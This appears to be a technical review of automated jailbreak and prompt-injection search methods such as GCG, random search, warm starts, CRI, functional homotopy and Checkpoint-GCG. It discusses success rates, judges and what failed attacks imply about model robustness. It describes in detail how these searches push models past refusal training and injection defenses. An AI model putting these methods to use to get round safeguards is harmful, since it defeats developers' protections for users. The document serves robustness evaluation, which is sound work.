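# Warm starts in adversarial prompt optimization and what attack cost says about robustness

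## How a search for a jailbreak works and what its failure shows

Adversarial prompt optimization is an automatic search for text that makes a language model do something its developer tried to prevent. Researchers use it mainly to test models. They run the search with a fixed amount of effort, count how often it succeeds, and take a low count as evidence that the model is robust. But the count also depends on the text the search started from, whether it reused the result of an earlier attack (a warm start), and how long it ran.

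After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer fine-tunes it to give answers that people judge safe and to decline harmful requests. This phase is called refusal training, and Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) also call it safety alignment in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. A jailbreak is an input that makes such a model comply with a request it should refuse. People wrote early jailbreaks by hand, revising a prompt until it worked, but research has since moved largely to automatic methods.

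In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides an instruction in material that the model processes for the user, such as an email it has to summarize. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, attribute the weakness to models' difficulty in distinguishing instructions they should follow from data they should only read. The same search programs work for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and research on prompt injection provides a harmless target that can be used to explain them. In a common test, a user asks for outdoor activities that suit the weather, and the weather data contain an extra line telling the model to print the word "Hacked". The attack succeeds if the response begins with that word.

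An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the probability of a given output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and read the responses. Some commercial interfaces fall in between because they also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An attacker without the target's weights can develop an attack on a surrogate, a different model whose weights are available, and then try it on the target.

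### What the search minimizes

A search needs a score that can improve little by little. Whether the model complied is a yes-or-no matter, and for nearly every random string the answer is no, so it gives the search nothing to follow. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a substitute that most later work has kept. They chose an opening for the response and searched for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens added to the request, that makes this opening as likely as possible. In symbols, the search minimizes the loss

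$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^{*} \mid x \oplus s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y^{*}_{i} \mid x \oplus s \oplus y^{*}_{<i})$$

where x is the request, s the suffix, and y* the chosen opening, H tokens long. The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the opening, and it grows as the opening becomes less likely.

If the opening is "Hacked", treated as a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9. A change to the suffix that raises the probability to 0.01 lowers the loss to 4.6. The model still would not print the word, but the lower loss shows that the change helped. Once the probability exceeds 0.5 (a loss below 0.69), "Hacked" must be the most likely first token, so a model that always picks the most likely token will print it.

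For a harmful request, the search usually targets an affirmative opening that restates the request. Zou and colleagues chose this target because they found that a model that has begun by agreeing to the specific request tends to go on and answer it. Targeting a complete harmful answer would require one exact wording when many would do, and would tie the suffix to a single request. Targeting only the first word would be too loose, because a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" a likely first word.

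That tendency has weakened in newer models. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) show a response that begins with the target opening and then refuses. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 attacks on four models from the Llama and Gemma families and labeled every response by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was complete and faithful to the request. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Lower loss reduced outright refusals, but incomplete and unfaithful answers took their place (one reply turned a request about explosives into gardening advice), and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu, Amos and colleagues also wrote the opening into the model's response, which drives the loss to zero, and let the model continue. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate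 hardly rose.

A search can fully meet its objective and still produce no jailbreak, because the objective is slightly wrong. Researchers have greatly raised success rates by changing only the objective, while keeping the same search and attacking the same models. Zhu and colleagues chose openings that suit each model's style and lead to full answers, and the success rate on Llama-3 rose from about 15% to 70%. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed opening with an objective that accounts for the model's whole range of likely responses, which roughly doubled the success rate on two safety-tuned Llama models.

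### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The search algorithm that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It has to cope with the fact that tokens are discrete. An attacker on an image classifier can shift every pixel slightly, but no token lies slightly to one side of another, and the possibilities are too many to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, there are about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG improves a suffix one token at a time. A step goes like this:

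1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix. For every token in the vocabulary, this gives an estimate of how far the loss would fall if that token stood there.
2. For each position, shortlist the k tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw B candidates at random from the shortlists. Each candidate differs from the current suffix in a single token.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its actual loss.
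5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss as the new suffix.
6. Let the model respond. Stop if the response matches the target, and otherwise return to the first item until the allowed steps run out.

The success test at the end of each step follows Yang and colleagues' description; the original algorithm runs for its full number of steps.

The algorithm uses the gradient only to narrow down the candidate token swaps. The gradient gives a linear estimate that works well for tiny changes, but swapping a whole token is a larger change, so the algorithm evaluates the candidates exactly before choosing one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one, which takes less compute, and leaves the exact comparison unchanged.

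In the third item, GCG draws candidates from all positions at once, which matters a great deal. An older method, AutoPrompt, first picks one position and compares replacements only there. With the same number of candidates per step, Zou and colleagues got Vicuna-7B, an open model with light safety training, to output an exact harmful string in 88% of cases with GCG and 25% with AutoPrompt. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. An evaluator with only AutoPrompt would have thought Llama-2 nearly immune.

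The original settings are a suffix of 20 tokens, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, 512 candidates per step and 500 steps. The suffix begins as a row of exclamation marks. This is a cold start, because the text holds no information about the model or the request. The shortlists allow 5,120 swaps at each step, and the algorithm tries at most a tenth of them. Over a whole run it tries at most 256,000 of the 10^90 possible suffixes, so which ones it tries depends on where it begins. When Jia and colleagues ran GCG on the same request from four different starting symbols, the loss fell at different speeds.

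Random search does not use gradients. In the version that Andriushchenko and colleagues use, the attacker appends a 25-token suffix, changes a few neighboring tokens at a random position, and keeps the change if it raises the probability of the first word of the desired opening. They allow up to 10,000 iterations and up to ten restarts, and they wrap the request in a handwritten prompt template that contributes to the attack's success. The method needs only one token's probability, so attackers can also run it against commercial models whose interfaces return that number. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses blind guessing as its gradient-free baseline instead. That method draws all ten suffix tokens afresh in every iteration, without building on earlier improvements as random search does.

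### Judges, budgets and success rates

With "Hacked" anyone can see whether an attack worked. With a harmful request someone or something has to decide whether the response really complies, and that rule, model or person is the judge. The attack budget is the limit on what the attacker may spend, in search steps, computation, money, time or target calls (a target call is one response generated by the model under attack). Given a judge J and a budget of B target calls per request, the attack success rate over n requests is

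$$\mathrm{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{i,t}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le B\,\right]$$

where q_i is a request and y_{i,t} the model's response on attempt t. This is the form that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out. It is a share of requests and not of responses: a request counts as broken if a single one of its B responses passes.

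Two public test suites supply most of the requests and rules in this field. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) collected 510 harmful behaviors and tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. It fixed response length because length alone could shift a success rate by up to 30%. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) offers 100 behaviors, a shared judge, a leaderboard and an archive of attack strings that researchers submit.

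The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, gave them to three models, and translated the responses back. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases by keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model given detailed scoring instructions. In 31 of 50 responses examined, the model had only translated the request into English. This explains much of the gap, because keyword matching counts such a response as a success even though it gives no help.

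Some judges are more accurate than the keyword rule. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses. The keyword rule agreed with the experts 56% of the time and marked 64% of the harmless responses as harmful. Llama-3-70B, the language model they adopted, agreed 91% of the time and marked 12% of the harmless responses as harmful. Judges may agree with humans less often on the odd text that attacks produce, however. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had marked as harmful, of which human labelers found only 1,437 harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these responses. Their accuracy over a whole test should be higher, because this sample left out the plain refusals that judges seldom get wrong. But an attack's success rate counts the responses that a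 judge marks as harmful, and errors are common among those. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false positives.

### What a failed search shows

A single real success shows that a weakness exists, because anyone can run the input again. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) uses the term "existence proof" for this kind of red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). A failure shows only that this search, from this starting text and within this budget, found nothing.

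The same point holds for rates. Suppose a test has n requests, and for v of them some input allowed by the test's rules would make the model comply. If a search finds such inputs for m of the requests, m cannot exceed v. The measured rate m/n is therefore a lower bound on the true vulnerability v/n, but m/n alone is not enough to determine how much higher v/n is.

The bound fails if the judge counts enough harmless responses as successes to push m above v. If the judge instead misses real successes, m is too small, and the bound is still true but looser. This is a reason to prefer a strict judge when the aim is to show that a model is vulnerable. Chao and colleagues gave a similar reason for choosing theirs, accepting that a conservative judge might lower the success rates of all attacks.

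Researchers studying image classifiers recognized this before chatbots became targets. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, described the error rate under attack as a lower bound on the worst case, and showed how loose the bound can be when evaluators run several attacks and report only the best one. If each of 100 attacks breaks a different one of 100 examples, the best attack gives an error rate of 1%, but the worst-case error rate is 100%. Goodfellow proposed counting an example as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) frames the bound in terms of robustness instead of error, and asks for adaptive attacks, designed against the particular defense, "to give an upper bound of robustness".

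Attacks on the same language model can have very different success rates. On Llama-2-7B, Chao and colleagues measured a success rate of 3% for GCG at its default settings. A random search with a handwritten template and a suffix from an earlier attack reached 90% on the same model, with the same behaviors and the same judge. Zou and colleagues had reported 56% for GCG on this model, and Chao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to harder behaviors and a stricter judge. Success rates also vary widely on later models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tests 30 attacks on ten models under one judge, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 their success rates range from 0% to 94%. Six of the attacks scored zero, so a tester who used only one of those would have found no jailbreaks.

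Many evaluators use GCG. Yang and colleagues describe it as a standard robustness test, and developers of defenses against prompt injection have cited near-zero success rates for it. It is less useful for real attacks because, as *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) points out, its suffixes are gibberish that existing defenses detect easily. It is now used mainly for measurement, and the settings vary considerably between tests. Nguyen and colleagues ran 250 steps, half the original number. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* uses suffixes of 10 tokens and 128 candidates per step. *Claudini* (2026) holds computation and suffix length equal across more than 30 GCG-type methods, which makes them comparable with one another. Smaller settings save computation, but they make a failed attack weaker evidence that a model is robust.

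Failed attacks still provide some information about a model's robustness. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates when a clean result is strong evidence and finds that for common faults it can outweigh a reproduced failure of the model. For example, if a model gave harmful answers to 1% of one kind of request, 300 independent trials would produce no harmful answers only about 5% of the time. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a rate that high, but little evidence against a rate of one in a million. Kaur extends the analysis to automated attacks, where the value of a result depends on how differently the attack would perform against a sound model and a flawed one.

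If the judge's verdicts are correct, at least 90 of the 100 behaviors are breakable on Llama-2, but GCG broke only three. It therefore failed on at least 87 behaviors that another attack could break. Since GCG would almost certainly fail on a Llama-2 behavior whether or not it was breakable, a failure should cut the odds that the behavior is breakable by a factor of only about 1.03. On Vicuna, where GCG broke 80 of the 100, the same calculation gives a factor of at least five. An evaluator with a new model does not know which of the two it resembles, so a success rate near zero could mean either that the model is robust or that GCG searches badly on it. To tell these apart, the evaluator has to give the search a better start or a larger budget, or try another attack.

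## Reusing an attack found for an earlier request

A simple way to improve a search is to start it from a suffix that worked on another request. Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced this warm start for jailbreaks and called it self-transfer, because they reused the attack on new requests to the same model. They first ran random search on an easy request, where the model already assigned a fairly high probability to the first word of the desired opening. They then started the search on harder requests from the resulting suffix instead of the usual row of exclamation marks.

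They tried this on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their handwritten template alone never succeeded on Llama-2-7B. Adding random search that started from exclamation marks raised the success rate to 50%, and self-transfer raised it to 100%. On Gemma-7B the rates were 20%, 84% and 100%. On Llama-3-8B, random search succeeded on every request without an earlier suffix, so self-transfer could only save time. With self-transfer, most requests took fewer than 200 of the 10,000 iterations allowed.

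The self-transfer attacks on Llama-2 also have high success rates under other judges, at 90% with a keyword rule, 100% with Llama-3-70B and 88% with Llama Guard 2 (a model trained to classify unsafe text). An evaluator who had stopped after ordinary random search would have concluded that Llama-2 withstands this attack on half of the requests, even though the attack succeeds on nearly all of them when it starts from a different suffix.

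Self-transfer helped little against R2D2, a model trained on GCG attacks. The template alone succeeded on 8% of requests, and random search with self-transfer raised this to 12%. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the training, which taught R2D2 to refuse prompts built as a request followed by a suffix. When they switched to a prompt that contains an example of a harmful answer, the success rate rose to 90%, and adding random search raised it to 100%. A warm start improves the search within one form of attack, so its failure is weak evidence that other forms will fail.

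### Easy requests and generic openings

Jia and colleagues had the same idea for GCG at about the same time. They ran GCG on Llama-2 with requests from different categories and found that the loss fell quickly for fraud and slowly for pornography. Their "easy-to-hard" start therefore finds a suffix for a random request about fraud and begins every other search from that suffix. They expected this to work because the target openings for different requests share their first words and differ mainly in the part that restates the request. On the request they had used to compare four starting symbols, the loss fell faster from the earlier suffix than from any of the symbols. Their full method, I-GCG, succeeded on nearly 100% of requests on four models, but it also changes the target opening and can replace several tokens in one step, so the warm start explains only part of that result.

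If an attack carries over because requests share the first words of their target openings, an attacker could search for a suffix that produces those words first and adapt it to a specific request later. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) built a two-stage search called DeGCG on this idea in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*. They had tracked the loss of individual tokens in the target opening during a GCG run and concluded that the first token is the main obstacle. The usual loss weights every token equally, so changes in the other tokens' losses can hide progress on the first. DeGCG begins by minimizing the loss of the first token only, summed over many requests. The resulting suffix makes the model likely to begin with a word such as "Sure", whatever the request. The search then continues from that suffix with the full opening as its target.

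Liu and colleagues gave the two stages a combined 500 steps, the same number as ordinary GCG. They searched for one suffix on a set of HarmBench requests and tested it on requests not used in the search. On Llama-2, the success rate doubled from 19.5% to 39.0%, according to HarmBench's classifier. Since the total number of steps was equal, the gain cannot come from uncounted search steps. The gain was smaller on models that were easier to attack. The success rate rose from 69.4% to 81.1% on OpenChat-3.5 and from 81.2% to 86.2% on Starling, and it stayed at about 84% on Mistral.

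An attacker can also reuse many earlier suffixes at once by training a generative model on the output of earlier searches and using it to generate new suffixes. Liao and Sun proposed such a model, AmpleGCG, in 2024. Jia and colleagues describe it as capturing the distribution of adversarial suffixes.

### Choosing a start for each request

With self-transfer and I-GCG, the attacker picks one earlier attack more or less by hand and uses it for every request. In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) introduced Compliance Refusal Initialization (CRI), which automatically chooses an earlier attack for each new request.

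The attacker first collects N harmful requests (25 in the experiments) and sorts them into K groups of equal size. A sentence encoder turns each request into a vector, placing requests with similar wording or meaning close together, and a clustering algorithm uses these vectors to form the groups. For each group, the attacker searches for one suffix that works on all its members. Given a new request, the attacker adds each of the K suffixes to it separately, measures the loss, which LeVi and colleagues call the loss in the first step, and starts the search from the suffix with the lowest loss. Testing 25 suffixes takes 25 runs of the model, fewer than two steps of the search require.

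The ideal set of K suffixes would be

$$\mathcal{S}_K = \underset{|\mathcal{S}|=K}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\ \bigl[-\log p(y^{*}_{j}\mid x_j\oplus s)\bigr]$$

where x_j is one of the requests used for preparation and y*_j its target opening. The inner minimum means that each request counts only with the suffix that suits it best, so a good set can consist of specialists. Suppose suffix A gives losses of 0.2 and 2.0 on two requests, suffix B gives 2.0 and 0.2, and suffix C gives 1.0 on both. The best single suffix is C, with an average of 1.0 against 1.1 for the others. The best pair is A and B, because each request can then use the suffix that gives it a loss of 0.2.

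No one can check every possible set of suffixes, so the clustering serves as an approximation. LeVi and colleagues tried three values of K. With K = 25 (25-CRI), each preparation request gets its own suffix, optimized for that request alone. With K = 1 (1-CRI), a single suffix is optimized for all 25 requests. K = 5 (5-CRI) is a compromise.

### Results on Llama-2 and Vicuna

The main test used 50 HarmBench requests that were not used in the preparation. Every search had 500 steps and a 20-token suffix, and only the starting text differed. For comparison, LeVi and colleagues also started searches from punctuation, random tokens, and a suffix picked at random from the 25 that 25-CRI chooses from.

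| Start | Llama-2: ASR | Llama-2: median steps to success | Llama-2: average first-step loss | Vicuna: ASR | Vicuna: median steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 50% | 185 | 2.15 | 98% | 30 |
| Random tokens | 22% | 340 | 1.87 | 96% | 39 |
| Randomly chosen earlier attack | 78% | 122 | 1.61 | 96% | 12 |
| 1-CRI | 58% | 197 | 1.42 | 98% | 1 |
| 5-CRI | 98% | 3 | 0.68 | 100% | 6 |
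| 25-CRI | 100% | 2 | 0.67 | 98% | 3 |

On Llama-2, starting from any of the 25 earlier attacks adds 28 percentage points to the success rate achieved by starting from punctuation, and choosing well among them adds another 22. Evaluators who differed only in their choice of cold start would have reported success rates of 50% with punctuation and 22% with random tokens for the same model.

On Vicuna, every start succeeds on at least 96% of requests, so the choice of start affects only the speed. Vicuna has so little safety training that 500 steps are enough even from a poor start. On Llama-2, many cold searches run out of steps before they succeed. Testing on a model that is easy to attack can therefore make the starting text look unimportant, even when it would determine success on a harder one.

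The step counts understate the differences between starts on Llama-2 because they cover only successful searches. LeVi and colleagues report an average of 212 steps for the punctuation start, but the average would be at least 250 if its 25 failed searches had counted as 500 steps each. The median of 340 for random tokens therefore covers only the 11 requests on which that start succeeded, while the median of 2 for 25-CRI covers all 50. None of the counts include the work of preparing the suffixes.

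A median of two steps also means that half of the requests needed hardly any search. For these requests, one of the 25 suffixes already worked or almost worked, and measuring the loss was enough to find it. LeVi and colleagues gave the cold search, which starts from punctuation, 500 additional steps, but its success rate remained below that of 25-CRI.

An attack that failed on its own request can apparently still be a useful start for another. Only 44% of the 25 individual attacks prepared for Llama-2 had succeeded on their own request, so a random choice among them picked a failed attack more than half of the time. Starting from a random choice still led to success on 78% of requests. Even if the successful attacks had worked as starts every time, the failed ones must have worked in at least roughly 60% of cases, which is no worse than starting from punctuation.

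Of the five group suffixes behind 5-CRI, two succeeded on 60% and 64% of a separate set of validation requests, and the other three on 8% or less. Choosing by loss may work so well because it matches each request with a suffix that suits it, as the formula intends, or, more simply, mostly because it avoids the bad suffixes. Starting every search from the single best suffix in the pool would show how much the matching adds.

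The size of the benefit depends on the requests as well as the model. On 100 requests from AdvBench, an older collection that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, the search starting from punctuation already succeeded on 90% of requests on Llama-2, and the CRI versions reached 97% to 99%. The median number of steps fell from 64 to 1. AdvBench contains duplicate requests, which Jia and colleagues removed before their own tests, so a prepared suffix may sometimes be tested on a near-copy of the request it was found for. Duplicates cannot be the whole explanation, because LeVi and colleagues also used suffixes prepared on AdvBench on HarmBench requests, and success rates stayed high on both models.

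CRI can also improve attacks that already have a good start. AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreaks and uses a genetic algorithm to mix and mutate them into new, readable prompts. Its stronger version succeeded on 67% of AdvBench requests on Llama-2, and CRI raised this to 92%.

### Do the attacks share a direction?

LeVi and colleagues explain these results through the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. The activations at one layer form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers look for directions in that space that correspond to a behavior. The refusal direction, for example, is the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts. For an attack, the comparison is between the same kind of prompts with and without the jailbreak. At layer l, the attack's direction is

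$$\Delta a^{l} = \frac{1}{|A^{l}_{\text{jail}}|}\sum_{a\in A^{l}_{\text{jail}}} a\ -\ \frac{1}{|A^{l}_{\text{base}}|}\sum_{a\in A^{l}_{\text{base}}} a$$

where the two sets hold the activations at the last token of the instruction, with the jailbreak and without it. LeVi and colleagues then average over the layers. The measure comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), which first appeared as a preprint in 2024 and found signs that quite different jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism.

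LeVi and colleagues tracked these directions on Llama-2 while GCG ran. As the search went on, the directions for different requests became highly similar and moved further from refusal. The same was true of suffixes taken from earlier attacks. They concluded that each attack method pushes requests along a single "compliance direction" until the model answers. If so, a warm start helps because it has already moved the new request part of the way in that direction, and the first-step loss shows how far.

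They also tested whether a lower first-step loss predicts a faster success. For each request on Llama-2, they ran the search from 18 different starts and calculated the Spearman correlation between the first-step loss and the number of steps to success. This correlation is 1 if loss and steps rank the starts in the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The median across requests was 0.74. On Vicuna it was 0.46, with a median p-value of 0.057, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance.

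These correlations support the rule for choosing a start much more than they support the explanation. They relate loss to number of steps and don't involve activations, so any theory in which a lower starting loss leaves the search less to do would predict them. The selection of starts probably also raises the correlations. The 18 starts were punctuation, random tokens, a randomly chosen attack, and CRI suffixes prepared for 100 to 500 steps. Longer preparation generally gives a better start, so it would lower the loss and speed up success even if the loss were of little use for choosing among equally prepared suffixes.

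In two comparisons on Llama-2, the starting point with the lower average initial loss succeeded less often. Random tokens began with a lower loss than punctuation (1.87 against 2.15) but succeeded less than half as often. 1-CRI began with a lower loss than a randomly chosen attack (1.42 against 1.61), but its success rate was 20 points lower. The loss at the first step evidently doesn't fully measure how easily the search can continue from there.

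To show that a direction causes compliance, researchers have to change the activations directly without changing the prompt. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) describes such an experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. On harmful inputs that the model had refused, adding a jailbreak direction to the activations raised the success rate from 0% to 80%, while adding a random direction never raised it above 2%. In that model, moving the activations in the right direction is enough to produce compliance. The experiment doesn't show whether GCG suffixes on Llama-2 work the same way. One way to test that would be to block the direction during a search and see whether warm starts lose their advantage.

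An alternative explanation involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the one a language model is processing. According to *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), a successful suffix takes over the attention of the tokens just before the response and suppresses the model's representation of the actual instruction. The paper finds that starting from an existing suffix gives a search a strong head start in this hijacking, which would also explain why warm starts succeed. Both explanations could be true, since the change in attention could cause the change in activations.

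It seems unlikely that a single direction accounts for all jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026) measures two directions, one for how harmful the model represents a prompt as being and one for refusal, and finds that three kinds of attack affect them differently. DAN, a handwritten role-play prompt, suppresses refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, reverses the harmfulness signal while refusal becomes active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, suppresses both. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025) trains small classifiers to predict from a prompt's activations whether a jailbreak will succeed, then uses them to alter the activations. Non-linear classifiers changed compliance more, and more reliably, than linear ones, so a single direction probably leaves out part of the mechanism.

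These findings do not contradict the narrower claim made by LeVi and colleagues, who define the compliance direction separately for each attack method. Their own experiments are consistent with that claim. When they used a GCG suffix to start an attack that optimizes embedding vectors instead of tokens, the median number of steps fell only from 20 to 14.5, compared with 10 when they used a start produced by the embedding attack.

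### Judges, settings and newer models

The most serious doubt about the CRI results is that LeVi and colleagues judged the GCG attacks by keyword matching. In the appendix, they had GPT-4 rejudge the Llama-2 responses to attacks started from punctuation, random tokens, 1-CRI and 25-CRI. The best start remained the best, but GPT-4 counted only about 20% of its responses as jailbreaks, compared with 100% under the keyword rule. The median of two steps is therefore the number needed to get a response without a refusal phrase, and getting a useful harmful answer may take far longer. The GPT-4 comparison also leaves out the randomly chosen earlier attack, so it does not confirm that choosing by loss beats choosing at random.

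The 20% figure depends on how GPT-4 was told to judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six evaluation methods and finds that their agreement with human labels differs substantially, even when the same model is the judge. The most accurate methods did not rely on a single overall verdict. Still, the contrast with self-transfer is large, since Andriushchenko and colleagues' attacks succeeded at least 88% of the time on Llama-2 under all four of their judges. The evidence that starting from an earlier attack can raise a search from partial to nearly complete success is stronger for their random search than for CRI.

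The small number of candidates tried per step probably exaggerates the benefit too. LeVi and colleagues let GCG try 16 instead of the original 512, partly to make the effect of the starting point easier to see. When they raised the number to 64, a randomly chosen earlier attack came closer to 25-CRI, and 1-CRI matched or overtook the other starts. The gaps in the table may therefore be smaller at 512.

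The Llama-2 and Vicuna models in these tests date from 2023 and have seven billion parameters. LeVi and colleagues also ran GCG on two somewhat newer models of the same size. On DeepSeek-LLM-7B, every start quickly reached 100% success, much as on Vicuna. On Falcon3-7B, the CRI starts reached a higher success rate than the cold starts, and did so much sooner. They used Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B only as targets for suffixes found on other models. All of these are small open models, so the size of the benefit on them is a poor guide to the benefit on the much larger models that companies now deploy.

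Warm starts also make the resulting attacks less varied. LeVi and colleagues warn that a search that succeeds within a few steps stays close to where it began, and that training a model on such attacks could leave it less protected against other kinds. A high success rate is also harder for evaluators to interpret, because fifty successes derived from the same few suffixes may all exploit one weakness. If a developer fixed that weakness, the success rate could fall sharply while other attacks worked as well as before.

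## Starting from attacks on weaker or different models

An attacker who cannot break a model directly may be able to break a weaker one and then adapt the attack to the target in stages. This is a form of continuation, also called the homotopy method, a general technique for hard optimization problems. It solves a series of problems that begins with an easy one and ends with the hard one, using each solution as the starting point for the next problem.

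Suppose g is easy to minimize and f is hard. A homotopy is a continuous function H that turns one into the other:

$$H(s, 0) = g(s), \qquad H(s, 1) = f(s)$$

A simple choice is H(s, t) = (1 − t)g(s) + t f(s). The method minimizes H at t = 0, uses the result to start a search at t = 0.1, and continues up to t = 1. If the best s moves only slightly between neighboring problems, each search starts close to its solution. A cold search on f can get stuck at a point that no small change improves, even though much better points exist. Continuation can also fail when the best s jumps from one problem to the next, because the previous solution is then little help.

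### Weakening a model and working back

The loss in a jailbreak search depends on both the suffix and the model's weights. GCG keeps the weights fixed and changes the suffix, which is hard because tokens are discrete. Weights are ordinary numbers, so gradient descent can change them smoothly. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, used this to create easier versions of the problem:

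1. Fine-tune the target model to comply with harmful requests, and save copies of its weights along the way.
2. Find a suffix that works on a heavily weakened copy.
3. Use that suffix to start a search on a copy closer to the original.
4. Continue through the saved copies until the suffix works on the original model.

The finished attack works without the weakened copies. One round of fine-tuning, which takes about 20 minutes, is enough for all the test requests. To avoid attacking hundreds of copies in turn, Wang and colleagues start in the middle of the series. After a success they move halfway to the original model, and after a failure they go back to a weaker copy.

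They tested 200 requests, half from AdvBench and half from HarmBench, and used HarmBench's classifier as the judge. Their own search replaces tokens at random instead of using gradients to shortlist them. These are the success rates after 1,000 iterations:

| Search | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, cold start | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Random replacement, cold start | 37.5% | 47.0% |
| Random replacement, functional homotopy | 99.5% | 76.5% |

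The two random-replacement rows show the effect of continuation most clearly because both use the same search. Continuation also helped GCG, which reached success rates of 99.0% on Llama-2 and 77.5% on Llama-3 when it worked back from weakened copies of those models. On Mistral and Vicuna, every cold search succeeded at least 98% of the time within 500 iterations, so continuation could raise the success rate by at most two percentage points.

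Equal iteration counts do not mean equal effort here. When an attack on an intermediate copy fails, Wang and colleagues discard the suffix and leave its iterations out of the total, which favors their method. They do not report how many iterations they left out. But comparing by iteration also favors GCG, because a GCG iteration takes 85% longer than a random-replacement iteration. The uncounted iterations could matter a lot on Llama-3, where the two methods were almost level after 500 counted iterations (46.0% for homotopy and 44.5% for GCG). The gap on Llama-2 at that point, 86.5% against 53.5%, is harder to attribute to uncounted iterations.

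The series also has to begin with a weak enough model. Wang and colleagues took 25 requests on which GCG had failed and homotopy had succeeded, and repeated the homotopy attack starting from a copy that had been fine-tuned much less. It succeeded on only 13 with Llama-2 and 6 with Llama-3.

### Following a defense through its own training

A developer who trains a defense into a model also produces a similar series. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the developer can save a copy, or checkpoint, after each one. Early checkpoints are nearly as vulnerable as the undefended model. Yang and colleagues use these checkpoints in Checkpoint-GCG, a method for auditing defenses against prompt injection. They run GCG on the undefended model, starting from a row of exclamation marks, then use the resulting suffix to start a search on the next checkpoint, and repeat this until they reach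 the finished model. Each checkpoint gets up to 1,000 search steps, but if the loss hasn't improved for 250 steps, the search moves on with the best suffix so far.

Yang and colleagues tested two defenses. StruQ separates the user's instruction from the data with special markers and trains the model to obey only the instruction. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer answering the user over obeying the injected text. The attack had to make the response begin with "Hacked", as in the weather example. They attacked 50 samples per model and compared Checkpoint-GCG with two cold searches on the finished model. One had the usual 500 steps, and the other had as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used on the same sample across all checkpoints.

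| Defense | Model | Cold start, 500 steps | Cold start, equal total steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ | Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ | Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign | Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign | Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Without a defense, even the 500-step search succeeded on at least 98% of samples. An evaluator using that search would overestimate SecAlign, which cut the search's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 100% to 6%. Checkpoint-GCG shows that at least 88% of the samples can still be broken. Extra steps explain little of the difference, since they raised the cold search's success rate only from 6% to 12%. Although there are only 50 samples, the 95% intervals for 12% and 88% are roughly 6–24% and 76–94%, so chance cannot account for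 the gap.

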